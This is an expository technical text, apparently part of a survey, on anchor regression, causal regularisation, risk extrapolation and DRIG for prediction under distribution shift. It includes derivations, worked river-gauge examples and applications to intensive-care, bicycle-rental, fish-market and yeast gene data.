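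If the anchor acts on a confounder, the limit for large $\gamma$ is no longer causal but can still be stable. In the air temperature example, an anchor that shifts the temperature gives a slope of 2, the value at which the risk is constant, although the causal coefficient is 1.

The parameter $\gamma$ also has an interpretation that requires no causal model. If $X$, $Y$ and $W$ are jointly normal, the objective equals a quantile of the expected squared error given the anchor, as the anchor varies, and $\gamma$ is the same quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For example, $\gamma = 2.71$ gives the 90% quantile of this error, and $\gamma = 3.84$ gives the 95% quantile.

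### Bicycle rentals and gene activity

Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested anchor regression on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They predicted the square root of the count from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, with the day as the anchor. They split the data into five consecutive blocks and used each block once as the test set. Anchor regression lowered the 90% quantile of the daily squared error by 10% compared with least squares. The best $\gamma$ for this quantile was about 2, not far from the theoretical 2.71. They chose it on the test data, so the 10% is probably optimistic.

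In their other application, they tested whether associations between genes in one human tissue also appear in another. The data covered 13 tissues, and the anchors were technical and genetic characteristics of the samples. Prediction across tissues was very poor. A lasso explained 37% of the variance on average in new samples from the same tissue, but did slightly worse than a constant prediction in a different tissue. Still, ranking associations by their smallest absolute coefficient over $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gave top-20 lists that overlapped more across tissues than the lasso's did.

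### Intensive care in nine databases

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test so far in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They combined nine intensive-care databases from the United States, Europe and China, with about 400,000 patients, and used the database label as the anchor. They trained on six databases and kept the three that differed the most only for testing: a children's hospital, a hospital whose data covered only patients with suspected infections, and a group of Chicago hospitals with sparser records. To test on one of the six, they trained on the other five.

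Anchor boosting minimises the same objective as the linear method, but builds its predictor from many small decision trees. The linear method's worst-case guarantee does not extend to anchor boosting.

One task was to predict the logarithm of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. With a suitable $\gamma$ above 1, anchor boosting reduced the squared error by around 1% on four databases and 3% on the children's hospital data, compared with the same method at $\gamma = 1$. The linear version reduced the error by 1% to 3% on three databases and by less on two others. In predicting acute kidney injury, anchor boosting improved a standard accuracy measure for rare events by about 1% on some databases and 4% on the children's hospital data.

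Londschien and colleagues argue that such percentages understate the benefit. They calculated how many patients a model trained only on the target hospital's data would need to match each anchor model. For several databases, this number roughly doubled at the best $\gamma$. But the best $\gamma$ depended on the target hospital, and an analyst without outcomes from that hospital would not know it. Cross-validation over the training databases usually selected a value between 1 and 4, which the researchers consider too small for the three most dissimilar databases.

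The data also violated the theory's assumption of equal noise. Errors differed far more between databases than between values of $\gamma$, so the hospitals with the largest errors were not always those with the largest shifts. The method still helped when the anchors were diagnosis codes, even though hospitals usually assign these at the end of a stay, which violates the assumption that nothing influences the anchor.

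A small amount of local data can matter more than the choice of $\gamma$. At the children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients predicted creatinine as well as the anchor models trained on all six main databases. For five of those six databases, the external data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, depending on the task, and stopped improving predictions once 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available.

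## Causal regularisation: penalising the difference in risk between environments

Anchor regression gives a guarantee for shifts of limited strength, but it needs an observed source of the shifts and uses only changes in the mean. The causal Dantzig can use changes in variance, but it targets only the causal parameter and offers no compromise with ordinary accuracy. Kania and Wit address these limitations with causal regularisation, a path of predictors from pooled least squares to the causal Dantzig. The method needs data from an unshifted reference environment and one shifted environment, but the analyst does not have to observe what caused the shift.

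### The worst-case risk from two environments

Let $R_0$ be the risk in the reference environment and $R_A$ the risk under the shift $A$. If the shift is uncorrelated with the noise and does not act directly on the response, the constant-risk argument gives

$$R_A(\beta) = R_0(\beta) + d^\top E[AA^\top]\,d, \qquad d = C^\top(\beta_c - \beta),$$

where $\beta_c$ is the causal parameter and $C$ describes how a disturbance spreads among the variables. The same shift raises the predictors' second-moment matrix by $G_\Delta = G_A - G_0 = C\,E[AA^\top]\,C^\top$. The risk difference $R_\Delta = R_A - R_0$ is therefore

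$$R_\Delta(\beta) = (\beta - \beta_c)^\top G_\Delta\,(\beta - \beta_c) .$$

This is a non-negative quadratic form centred at the causal parameter $\beta_c$, where it equals zero. An analyst can estimate it without knowing $\beta_c$, because it is the difference between two mean squared errors.

A future shift whose second moments are at most $s$ times those of $A$ adds at most $s R_\Delta(\beta)$ to the reference risk, and the shift $\sqrt{s}A$ adds exactly that much. The worst-case risk is thus $R_0 + sR_\Delta$. Writing $R_+ = R_A + R_0$ for the pooled risk and substituting $R_0 = (R_+ - R_\Delta)/2$ gives

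$$\sup_{\tilde A}\ R_{\tilde A}(\beta) = \tfrac12 R_+(\beta) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2} R_\Delta(\beta), \qquad \lambda = 2s - 1 .$$

Causal regularisation minimises the right-hand side. With $G_+ = G_A + G_0$, and with $Z_+$ and $Z_\Delta$ for the sum and difference of the vectors $E[XY]$, setting the gradient to zero gives the closed form

$$\beta_\lambda = (G_+ + \lambda G_\Delta)^{-1}(Z_+ + \lambda Z_\Delta) .$$

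At $\lambda = 0$ this is pooled least squares, with equal weight on the two environments whatever their sample sizes. The corresponding shift strength is one half, so pooling already gives the best protection against shifts with half the observed mean square. As $\lambda$ grows, the solution approaches the causal Dantzig $G_\Delta^{-1}Z_\Delta$, provided that $G_\Delta$ is invertible. Rearranging the closed form shows how fast:

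$$\beta_\lambda - \beta_c = (G_+ + \lambda G_\Delta)^{-1}G_+\,(\beta_0 - \beta_c) .$$

For large $\lambda$, the remaining distance to the causal parameter shrinks in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

In the river example, suppose again that the shifted environment adds independent shifts with variance 1 to the rainfall and variance 4 to the gauge. The solution is then $(1-b,\ b)$ with $b = 1/(4 + 2\lambda)$.

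| $\lambda$ | $s$ | Coefficients | Reference risk | Shifted risk | Risk at five times the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 1 | (0.83, 0.17) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 2 | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.02 |
| 9 | 5 | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| $\infty$ | $\infty$ | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If only the rainfall shifts, the causal Dantzig has no unique solution, but causal regularisation still has one, because it requires only that $G_+$ be invertible. As $\lambda$ grows, its solution approaches the vector with the lowest pooled risk among those with a risk difference of zero. Here that vector is the least squares solution $(1/2, 1/2)$, which gives the gauge a nonzero coefficient.

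With finite samples, the estimated $G_\Delta$ can have negative eigenvalues, especially if some predictor did not shift. The sample objective then has no minimum once $\lambda$ is large enough, and the closed form returns a saddle point.

Kania and Wit also bound the sampling error for normal data with mean zero. With probability at least $1 - 2e^{-q}$, the true worst-case risk exceeds its sample version by at most

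$$s\,(\|\beta\|_1^2 + 1)\sum_{e}\operatorname{Var}(Y^e)\,\max_k \operatorname{Var}(X_k^e)\,\big(\sqrt{t_e} + t_e\big), \qquad t_e = \frac{4q + 8\log p}{n_e} ,$$

where the sum covers the two environments. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size and grows in proportion to the shift strength. Its constants are large. For ten predictors, 1,000 observations per environment, all variances equal to 1, $\|\beta\|_1 = 1$ and a probability of 90%, it is 0.82 at $s = 1$ and 4.1 at $s = 5$, while predicting zero has a risk of only 1 in the training environments.

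### The worst observed environment as a special case

The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their absolute difference, so

$$\max(R_0, R_A) = \tfrac12 R_+ + \tfrac12 |R_\Delta| .$$

Under the shift model, $R_\Delta$ is never negative, so taking its absolute value changes nothing. Causal regularisation with $\lambda = 1$ therefore minimises the risk in the worst observed environment, as group DRO does. Smaller values of $\lambda$ give solutions between pooling and this one, and larger values extrapolate beyond the observed data.

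The objective equals $sR_A + (1-s)R_0$. At $s = 1$ all the weight is on the shifted environment, so the solution is least squares in that environment. Above 1, the objective extrapolates by giving the reference risk a negative weight. The solution can then have a higher risk in the reference environment if this brings the two risks closer together. In the table, going from $\lambda = 1$ to $\lambda = 3$ raises both observed risks but lowers the risk from 1.28 to 1.02 at five times the shift.

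### Risk extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, reached the same objective by extending group DRO. Where group DRO requires non-negative weights on the environments' risks, risk extrapolation lets each weight fall to $-\kappa$. With $m$ environments, the worst choice puts $-\kappa$ on every environment except the one with the largest risk, which gives

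$$\max_{\sum_e w_e = 1,\ w_e \ge -\kappa}\ \sum_e w_e R_e = (1 + m\kappa)\max_e R_e - \kappa\sum_e R_e .$$

For two environments, the formula for the larger of two numbers turns this into

$$\tfrac12 R_+ + \tfrac{1 + 2\kappa}{2}\,|R_\Delta| .$$

This is the causal regularisation objective with $\lambda = 1 + 2\kappa$ whenever the risk difference is non-negative. The shift strength is then $s = 1 + \kappa$, so a minimum weight of −1 protects against shifts with twice the observed mean square.

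A mixture with negative weights may not describe any real population, because some of its probabilities can be negative. Under the linear shift model, however, the extrapolated risk is the risk in an environment whose shift is $\sqrt{s}$ times as large.

Krueger and colleagues showed why extrapolation can matter by training neural networks to tell images of the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Green digits belonged to the higher class 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. Colour predicted the class better than shape did in both training environments, so a network trained on any mixture of the two would still rely on colour. Group DRO reached a test accuracy of 22.3%, against 17.1% for ordinary training. Risk extrapolation reached 66.1%, and a variant that penalises the variance of the risks reached 68.7%. The best possible accuracy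 from shape alone was 75%. Some of these results used settings tuned on the test set, which probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. On four standard benchmarks, including a version of this digit task, the variance penalty gave accuracy within one percentage point of ordinary training.

The absolute value matters when the response is noisier in one environment. In the version of the river example with air temperature as a hidden confounder, the causal coefficient is 1 and least squares gives 1.5. Suppose the second environment adds a shift of variance 2 to the rainfall, while the river level in the first has extra noise of variance 2. The causal coefficient then has a risk of 4 in the first environment and 2 in the second. A large penalty on the absolute difference forces the two risks to be equal, which moves the coefficient to 2 and doubles the risk in the second environment to 4 without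 lowering the risk in the first.

The signed difference does not have this problem. Here the extra noise adds a constant to $R_\Delta$, which does not move its minimum, so the path still ends at 1. In simulations by Krueger and colleagues, risk extrapolation did poorly when the noise level varied between environments, which they attribute to the fact that the method cannot separate poor fit from unavoidable noise.

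### Equal risks or equal gradients

Penalising the absolute difference in risk pushes towards equal risks, while penalising the signed difference pushes towards equal gradients, since $R_\Delta$ has a gradient of zero exactly where $R_0$ and $R_A$ have the same gradient. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) also leads to equal gradients. It uses a single parameter to move from the average risk, through the worst mixture of environments, to a solution with equal gradients, which is the causal solution under certain conditions on how the environments differ.

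With one reference and one shifted environment, equal risks and equal gradients pick out the same vectors. They can differ when neither environment is a reference. Suppose one environment shifts only the rainfall in the river example and the other only the gauge, each with variance 1. The risk difference is then

$$(1 - \beta_1 - \beta_2)^2 - \beta_2^2 .$$

The difference in risk is zero along two lines, which cross at the causal parameter $(1, 0)$. Minimising the risk while keeping it equal across environments gives $(1, 1/4)$ or $(1/2, 1/4)$, each with a risk of 0.75 in both environments. The gradients are equal only at $(1, 0)$, where the risk is 1. A predictor chosen for equal risks would therefore have a lower training risk than the causal parameter but still depend on the gauge.

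Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, worked out when equal risks do identify the causal parameter. They use the same minimax objective with negative weights. Their condition is that some weighted average of the shift matrices $E[A^eA^{e\top}]$ in one group of environments exceeds, in every direction, some weighted average in another group. The reason is short. If $\beta$ has the same risk in all environments, its average risk is the same in the two groups, so

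$$d^\top\Big(\sum_{e} w_e E[A^eA^{e\top}] - \sum_{f} w'_f E[A^fA^{f\top}]\Big)d = 0 .$$

The matrix in brackets is positive definite, so $d$ must be zero and $\beta$ must be the causal parameter. A reference environment and one that shifts every predictor are enough, however many predictors there are. A reference and several environments that each shift a few predictors also work, as long as every predictor is shifted in at least one of them. In contrast, Krueger and colleagues' linear theorem requires three different interventions on each predictor.

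For finite $\kappa$, the distance to the causal parameter is at most a constant divided by $1 + m\kappa$. With two environments, this bound is $1/\lambda$ up to a constant, the same rate as for causal regularisation.

Negative weights can make the objective non-convex, so gradient descent might stop at a poor local solution. Under the same condition on the shifts, Wang, Hu and colleagues prove that every stationary point is close to the causal parameter when $\kappa$ is large. This makes the method practical with many predictors, whereas two methods that search through subsets took over half an hour with 25 predictors. The argument depends on the response's own noise having the same variance in every environment, as the example with a noisier river shows.

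### Several shifted environments

Kennerberg and Wit (2023), in *Optimal worst-risk minimization in structural equation models with random coefficients*, extend causal regularisation to one reference environment and $k$ shifted ones. The coefficients of the structural equations can vary randomly between observations, but their distribution must be the same in all environments. Shifts may also act directly on the response.

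The uncertainty set contains every shift that is at most $s$ times as strong, in second moments, as some combination $\sum_i w_iA_i$ with $\sum_i w_i^2 = 1$. If shifts from different environments are uncorrelated and have mean zero, the second moments of such a combination are an average of the environments' own, with weights $w_i^2$. The worst case puts all the weight on the environment with the largest risk, so the worst-case risk is

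$$R_0(\beta) + s\,\Big(\max_i R_i(\beta) - R_0(\beta)\Big) .$$

This combines the two approaches in one formula. At $s = 1$ it is the largest risk over the shifted environments, and for larger $s$ it extrapolates from the reference through the worst of them. The worst environment depends on $\beta$, so there is no simple closed form, unlike with two environments. Kennerberg and Wit prove that the minimiser is unique and that their estimator converges to it, except on a set of parameter values with zero volume. Their exact estimator requires the roots of polynomials, which they approximate by bisection.

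*Causality-oriented robustness*, by Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), averages over the environments instead. The method, called DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), minimises

$$R_0(\beta) + \gamma\sum_e \omega_e\,\big(R_e(\beta) - R_0(\beta)\big),$$

where the weights $\omega_e$ are non-negative and sum to one over all environments, including the reference. At $\gamma = 0$ this is least squares in the reference environment, and at $\gamma = 1$ it is pooled least squares. With two equally weighted environments, DRIG gives the same predictor as causal regularisation with $\lambda = \gamma - 1$.

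Averaging over environments and maximising over them protect against different combinations of shifts. Suppose there is a reference environment, a second that shifts the rainfall with variance 1, and a third that shifts the gauge with variance 1. At $s = 1$, the set used by Kennerberg and Wit contains either shift alone with variance 1, or both with variance 1/2, but not both with variance 1. DRIG with equal weights and $\gamma = 3$ does protect against both shifts occurring together with variance 1.

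### Shifts in variance and in the response

DRIG's guarantee covers changes in the mean and the variance of the noise, and these can affect the response and hidden variables as well as the predictors. Let $v$ be the vector of all noise and shifts that enter the equations for the predictors and the response in a new environment, and let $S_e$ be its second-moment matrix in training environment $e$. As in the argument for anchor regression, the risk is $u_\beta^\top E[vv^\top]u_\beta$ for a vector $u_\beta$ that depends only on the coefficients. The DRIG objective is therefore exactly the worst-case risk over all environments with

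$$E[vv^\top] \preceq S_0 + \gamma\sum_e \omega_e (S_e - S_0) .$$

The result assumes $S_0 \preceq S_e$ for every $e$, so that the reference has the smallest second moments in every direction. An analyst can check this from data, because it holds exactly when the observed joint second moments of the predictors and response have the same ordering. Shen and colleagues also give a weaker version, in which one group of environments has sufficiently stronger shifts than another.

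If the environments differ only in their means, DRIG and anchor regression have the same objective. Otherwise, DRIG protects against a larger set of shifts than anchor regression does at the same $\gamma \geq 1$. With two environments, anchor regression can extend its protection in at most two directions, while DRIG can extend it in every direction if all the variables shift.

An example from Shen and colleagues has one predictor and a causal coefficient of 2. The noise terms of the predictor and the response have variance 1 and covariance 0.5. A second environment adds a shift with mean 0.5 and variance 1 to the predictor, so its mean square is 1.25. The moments determine each method's coefficient and its risk under a new shift with mean square $q$:

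| Method | Coefficient | $q = 0$ | $q = 1.25$ | $q = 12.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, reference only | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.88 |
| Pooled least squares | 2.31 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 1.97 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ | 2.24 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.51 |
| Group DRO | 2.22 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1.44 |
| DRIG, $\gamma = 5$ | 2.12 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Causal parameter | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

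Most of the training shift is in the variance. Anchor regression does not amplify variance shifts, so it ends up close to group DRO. DRIG is slightly worse than both at the observed shift but much better when the shift is ten times as strong.

A shift in the response moves the limit for large $\gamma$ away from the causal parameter. In a second version of the example, the response also shifts slightly, and the average product of the two shifts is 0.15. The limit is then $2 + 0.15/1.25 = 2.12$. The extra 0.12 is useful for prediction because a shift in the predictor now carries information about the shift in the response. In general, the limit equals the causal parameter if every predictor shifts and neither the response nor the hidden variables do. The robustness guarantee does not depend on these conditions.

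### Two environments without a reference

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) drops both the reference environment and the linear structural model. The method needs two environments with finite second moments, at least one of which has an invertible second-moment matrix for the predictors.

Without a reference, $G_\Delta$ can have both positive and negative eigenvalues. The risk difference is then shaped like a saddle, and minimising it makes no sense. Its stationary points still solve $G_\Delta\beta = Z_\Delta$, the equation of the causal Dantzig. Berarducci and colleagues take a solution $\beta^*$ as the centre and replace every eigenvalue of $G_\Delta$ with its absolute value. Calling the resulting matrix $G_\Delta^+$, they define the convexified risk difference

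$$R_\Delta^+(\beta) = (\beta - \beta^*)^\top G_\Delta^+\,(\beta - \beta^*)$$

and minimise $\tfrac12 R_+ + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}R_\Delta^+$. The solution has the same form as before:

$$\beta_\lambda = (G_+ + \lambda G_\Delta^+)^{-1}(Z_+ + \lambda G_\Delta^+\beta^*) .$$

If several vectors solve the equation for $\beta^*$, they all give the same penalty. If none does, Berarducci and colleagues add nonlinear functions of the predictors, such as splines, and assume that the best prediction from the enlarged set is the same in both environments. The new penalty also removes the saddle points that sampling error can create in the original method.

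When $G_\Delta$ has no negative eigenvalues, the convexified difference equals the original one minus a constant, so the estimator is the same as Kania and Wit's. A simulation of this case used the causal structure of the river example. One environment shifted both predictors, and the other shifted only the second, less strongly. The path approached the causal parameter $(1, 0)$. It also did so when one environment shifted only the first predictor and the other only the second, a situation where equal risks can give a parameter other than the causal one.

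In this second situation, using absolute eigenvalues makes the estimate depend on the units of measurement. With shifts of variance 1 in the rainfall and the gauge, the solution at $\lambda = 1$ is $(0.74, 0.32)$. Recording the gauge reading in millimetres instead of centimetres, then converting the coefficient back, changes the solution to $(0.94, 0.27)$. Least squares and the original causal regularisation do not depend on the units. Standardising the predictors first fixes their scale by convention, but the uncertainty set still depends on that convention.

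Berarducci and colleagues require two kinds of invariance for the path to end at the causal parameter in general. The average response given its causes must be the same linear function in both environments, and the average product of the predictors with the causal residual must also be the same. The second condition, together with an invertible $G_\Delta$, is enough to identify the coefficients. The first ensures that these coefficients describe the average response given its causes, and rules out hidden confounders that would bias a regression on those causes.

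The method also runs on systems with no shared mechanism. In one example, the first environment has $X_1$ determining $Y$ and $Y$ affecting $X_2$, while the second has both predictors determining $Y$ through a logarithm. The path settles at $(1.27, -0.19)$. These coefficients have no causal meaning, and nothing in such a system indicates what a third environment would look like.

### What the generalised guarantee covers

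The generalised guarantee uses the second-moment matrix $M_e$ of the predictors and the response together. For any distribution with finite second moments, the risk is

$$R_e(\beta) = \begin{pmatrix}\beta\\ -1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} M_e \begin{pmatrix}\beta\\ -1\end{pmatrix} .$$

Let $M_+$ be the sum of the two training matrices and $M_\Delta^+$ the matrix that represents $R_\Delta^+$ in the same way. The uncertainty set contains every distribution with

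$$M_e \preceq \tfrac12 M_+ + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}M_\Delta^+ .$$

Multiplying both sides by the vector $(\beta, -1)$ gives $R_e(\beta) \le \tfrac12 R_+(\beta) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}R_\Delta^+(\beta)$. The bound is sharp because a normal distribution whose second moments equal the right-hand matrix attains it.

The proof needs no causal or linear assumption because the set is defined by the quantity that determines the risk. The difficulty is in deciding whether a future environment belongs to the set. Under the original shift model, an assumption about the shift in the predictors was enough to decide this, because the mechanism determined how the response would change. Now the analyst also has to assume limits on the response's mean square and on its products with the predictors. At a new hospital with no recorded outcomes, the analyst can check only the part that concerns the predictors.

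One of these limits does not loosen as $\lambda$ grows. At $\beta = \beta^*$ the penalty is zero, so every environment in the set must satisfy

$$R_e(\beta^*) \le \tfrac12 R_+(\beta^*) .$$

The risk of $\beta^*$ in the new environment is at most its average risk over the two training environments. If its two training risks differ, the training environment with the higher risk is outside the set for every value of $\lambda$.

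This happens in an example that Berarducci and colleagues use to show that robust prediction need not be causal. A hidden variable $H$ affects both the first predictor and the response:

$$X_1 = H + \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + H + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 = -Y + \varepsilon_2 .$$

All the noise terms and $H$ have variance 1. The second environment adds normal shifts to $X_1$ (mean 2, variance 1), $X_2$ (mean 1, variance 1) and $Y$ (mean 3, variance 4). The causal parameter is $(1, 0)$, but the fitted path ends near $(0.44, -0.92)$. If the shifts are independent, the limit computed from the exact moments is about $(0.59, -0.90)$, so the reported value probably includes some sampling error.

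The exact limit differs from the causal parameter, which is an advantage here. The causal parameter has a risk of 15 in the second environment because it does not account for the shift in the response. The exact limit has a risk of 2.33 because $X_2$ moves with the response and can be used to predict most of that shift.

The guarantee understates the worst-case risk. The limit's risk is 1.19 in the first training environment and 2.33 in the second, but the formula gives a worst-case risk of 1.76, their average, for every $\lambda$. The estimator is still sound, because the constant missing from the penalty does not change the minimiser. DRIG keeps the constant and applies to this example, which is linear and has a reference environment. For the same coefficients, it gives a worst-case risk of $1.19 + 1.14s$, which rises with the shift strength $s$ and equals the correct 2.33 at $s = 1$.

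### Using the environment as an anchor

An analyst with two environments could instead run anchor regression with the environment label as the anchor. Berarducci and colleagues compare the two methods in the simulation where each environment shifts a different predictor. The shift in $X_1$ in the first environment has mean 3, the shift in $X_2$ in the second has mean 1, and both shifts have variance 1.

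With a two-valued label, anchor regression imposes a single condition in the limit, that the average residual is the same in both environments. For these shifts the condition is $3\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 3$. The causal parameter satisfies it, but so does every other point on the line. Anchor regression picks the point with the lowest pooled squared error, which is about $(0.82, 0.27)$ with equal sample sizes and no intercept. Causal regularisation approaches $(1, 0)$ because the second moments supply one equation per predictor. Anchor regression would need at least one more environment with a different pattern of mean shifts to do the same.

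## What stability costs in accuracy, and how to choose the penalty

In causal regularisation, a larger penalty weight $\lambda$ protects against stronger shifts, but it raises the risk in environments that resemble the training ones. It also makes the coefficients harder to estimate. The estimation error shrinks as the sample grows, but the higher risk near the training environments would remain even with unlimited data.

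### The cost with unlimited data

Suppose that only the gauge shifts in the river example, so that $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_Y$ and $X_2 = Y + \varepsilon_2 + A$, where rainfall and noise have variance 1. The disturbance $A$ is absent in the reference environment and has variance 1 in the shifted one. A predictor with coefficients $(1-b,\ b)$ has the error $(1-b)\varepsilon_Y - b(\varepsilon_2 + A)$. Its risk at shift variance $a$ is therefore

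$$(1-b)^2 + b^2(1+a),$$

which is smallest at the gauge weight found earlier, $b = 1/(2+a)$. Since the observed shift has variance 1, the best predictor for shift strength $s$ gives the gauge a weight of $b = 1/(2+s)$.

| Predictor | Weight on gauge | Risk at $a=0$ | Risk at $a=1$ | Risk at $a=10$ | Causal parameter better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares ($s=1/2$) | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 2.12 | $a > 3$ |
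| Worst observed environment ($s=1$) | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.67 | $a > 4$ |
| Causal regularisation, $s=10$ | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 | $a > 22$ |
| Causal parameter | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

Moving from pooling to $s=1$ raises the risk by only 0.04 when the gauge works normally and lowers it by 0.45 when the shift variance is 10. Increasing $s$ to 10 lowers the risk at that shift by another 0.75, but raises the risk with a normal gauge from 0.56 to 0.85.

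Setting the risk equal to 1 gives $a = 2s + 2$, the value in the last column. Each predictor therefore beats the causal parameter until the shift variance reaches $2s + 2$, which is more than twice the variance it was designed for. The causal parameter is the best of the four only if the gauge can become extremely unreliable.

The formula also gives the price of misjudging the future shift. If the analyst prepares for strength $s$ and the shift variance turns out to be $a$, the risk exceeds the best possible value by

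$$\frac{(a-s)^2}{(2+a)(2+s)^2} .$$

Preparing for a shift of 1 and meeting a shift of 10 adds 0.75 to the risk, while preparing for 10 and meeting 1 adds only 0.19. In this example, overestimating the shift never adds more than 0.5, but there is no limit to how much underestimating it can add.

A cautious choice is not always best. The risk is linear in $a$, so a predictor's average risk over many future places depends only on their average shift variance. Suppose nine places in ten have a normal gauge and the tenth has a shift variance of 10. The average is 1, so the predictor for $s=1$ has the lowest average risk, 0.67, compared with 0.85 for $s=10$. But in the tenth place its risk is 1.67, compared with 0.92 for $s=10$, so the right choice depends on how much that place matters.

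### The cost of estimating the coefficients

The closed form of the estimator shows why a strong penalty makes the coefficients noisy. Collecting the terms for each environment gives

$$\hat\beta_\lambda = \big[(1+\lambda)\hat G_A - (\lambda-1)\hat G_0\big]^{-1}\big[(1+\lambda)\hat Z_A - (\lambda-1)\hat Z_0\big],$$

where the hats mark sample averages. For $s = 10$, which means $\lambda = 19$, the estimator multiplies the moments of the shifted environment by 20 and subtracts 18 times those of the reference. What the two environments have in common largely cancels. Their sampling errors are independent, so they do not cancel.

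Suppose the noise and the shift are normal and the analyst knows that the two coefficients sum to one, so only $b$ needs estimating. With $n$ observations per environment, the large-sample variance of the estimate is about $0.13/n$ for pooled least squares, $0.22/n$ for $s=1$, $3.5/n$ for $s=10$ and $7/n$ for the causal Dantzig. With 250 observations per environment, the standard errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.12 and 0.17, respectively.

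An error of 0.17 matters most under the strong shifts that the causal Dantzig is meant for. If the shift variance is 1,000, a gauge weight of 0.17 in either direction raises the risk from 1 to about 29. That is still far below the risk of pooled least squares, about 161, but unlike the risk of the causal parameter, it changes with the shift variance.

The variance also depends on how much the training environments differ. If the observed shift has variance $a$, the causal Dantzig's variance is approximately $(6+a)/(na^2)$. Halving $a$ from 1 to 0.5 raises this from $7/n$ to $26/n$. At $a = 0.1$ the approximation is no longer reliable, because even with 1,000 observations per environment, the estimated difference in second moments has the wrong sign in about 22% of samples.

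### Bounds and simulations

The margin in Kania and Wit's finite-sample bound reflects the same problem, because it grows in proportion to $s$. The printed margin is also too small, because the proof uses the factor $1 + \|\beta\|_1^2$ where it needs $(1 + \|\beta\|_1)^2$. In the earlier numerical example, where $\|\beta\|_1 = 1$, the correction doubles the margin from 0.82 to 1.64 at $s=1$. The proof also multiplies the variance of the response by the largest predictor variance, which is valid only if both are at least 1.

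A second version of the bound covers the average error in a future sample instead of the expected error, and adds a term that depends on the size of that sample. In simulations with 1,000 repetitions at each sample size, the gap between estimated and true worst-case risk shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, which supports the bound's predicted rate but not its constants.

For a particular model, a bootstrap interval is likely to be more useful. The analyst selects $\lambda$ on one part of the data and refits the model on a fresh part. Resampling both environments then gives an interval for the risk difference $R_\Delta$. Since the worst-case risk is $R_0 + sR_\Delta$, $R_\Delta$ is the rate at which that risk rises as shifts get stronger. In 500 simulated datasets per sample size, the 95% intervals had approximately the right coverage even in small samples.

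Kania and Wit also compared causal regularisation with the causal Dantzig in simulations. They trained on 250 or 1,000 observations per environment and tested on a million observations with shift variances 10, 100 and 1,000 times the observed one. With unlimited data, the best penalty for a shift 1,000 times as strong would be $\lambda = 1{,}999$, which gives practically the causal Dantzig. With these sample sizes, however, smaller penalties could do much better. The causal Dantzig's results varied so much that Kania and Wit reported medians instead of means.

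In a further simulation, the strength of the training shift was set to variances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and $\lambda$ was chosen by cross-validation. Causal regularisation had the lower median risk outside the training data in every case.

### What cross-validation selects

Kania and Wit choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They divide each environment into folds. For each candidate $\lambda$, they fit the model with one fold held out and compute the absolute difference between the two environments' risks on that fold. They average this difference over the folds and select the $\lambda$ with the smallest average. For normal data, they prove that this choice becomes as good as one made knowing the true risk difference, provided that the training folds come to resemble the full sample.

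However, the true risk difference does not depend on the strength of future shifts. In the river example it is $b^2$, which is smallest at $b=0$. With unlimited data, cross-validation would therefore select the causal parameter, with a risk of 1, even if the gauge's shift variance never exceeded 1, in which case the predictor for $s=1$ would guarantee a risk of at most 0.67. With limited data it selects a smaller $\lambda$ only because the large-$\lambda$ end of the path is too noisy. The analyst still has to decide how strong a future shift to protect against, because cross-validation shows only how large a penalty the sample can support.

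Unequal noise in the response can distort this criterion, as it can a penalty on the absolute difference. Suppose the river levels recorded in the reference environment contain an extra error of variance 0.16, which does not affect the gauge. The risk difference becomes $b^2 - 0.16$, and its absolute value is zero at $b = 0.4$. Cross-validation would then select pooled least squares, however much data there was, although the gauge is as unreliable as before.

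Berarducci and colleagues instead minimise the convexified risk difference on the held-out data. This avoids the problem with a constant difference in noise, but the convexified difference is also smallest at the end of the path. In two of their simulations, where the path led to the causal parameter, cross-validation chose $\lambda = 30$, the largest value available. In the example where the response also shifted, it chose 9.2, but none of these values contains information about a third environment.

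The convexified difference is also harder to evaluate because its centre is an estimate, which is poor if the environments are similar or the folds are small. Berarducci and colleagues note that cross-validation may then favour an intermediate penalty.

### Fish prices and yeast genes

Kania and Wit tested causal regularisation on two real datasets. The first comes from the Fulton fish market in New York, where the task was to predict the logarithm of the quantity sold in a day from the logarithm of the average price. The reference environment was days with fair weather, and the shifted environment was stormy days, with winds above 18 knots and waves above 4.5 feet. They trained the model on data from Mondays, Tuesdays and Thursdays and tested it on Wednesdays. It had a lower error than the causal Dantzig in all 1,000 resamples of the test data.

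The second dataset is the yeast gene-deletion data, with 262 samples from ordinary yeast as the reference environment. Kania and Wit chose as the response the never-deleted gene whose average activity differed most between the two environments. The predictors were the ten deleted genes with the largest differences. They split the deletion data into 25 parts and left out each in turn, and their method again had a lower error than the causal Dantzig every time.

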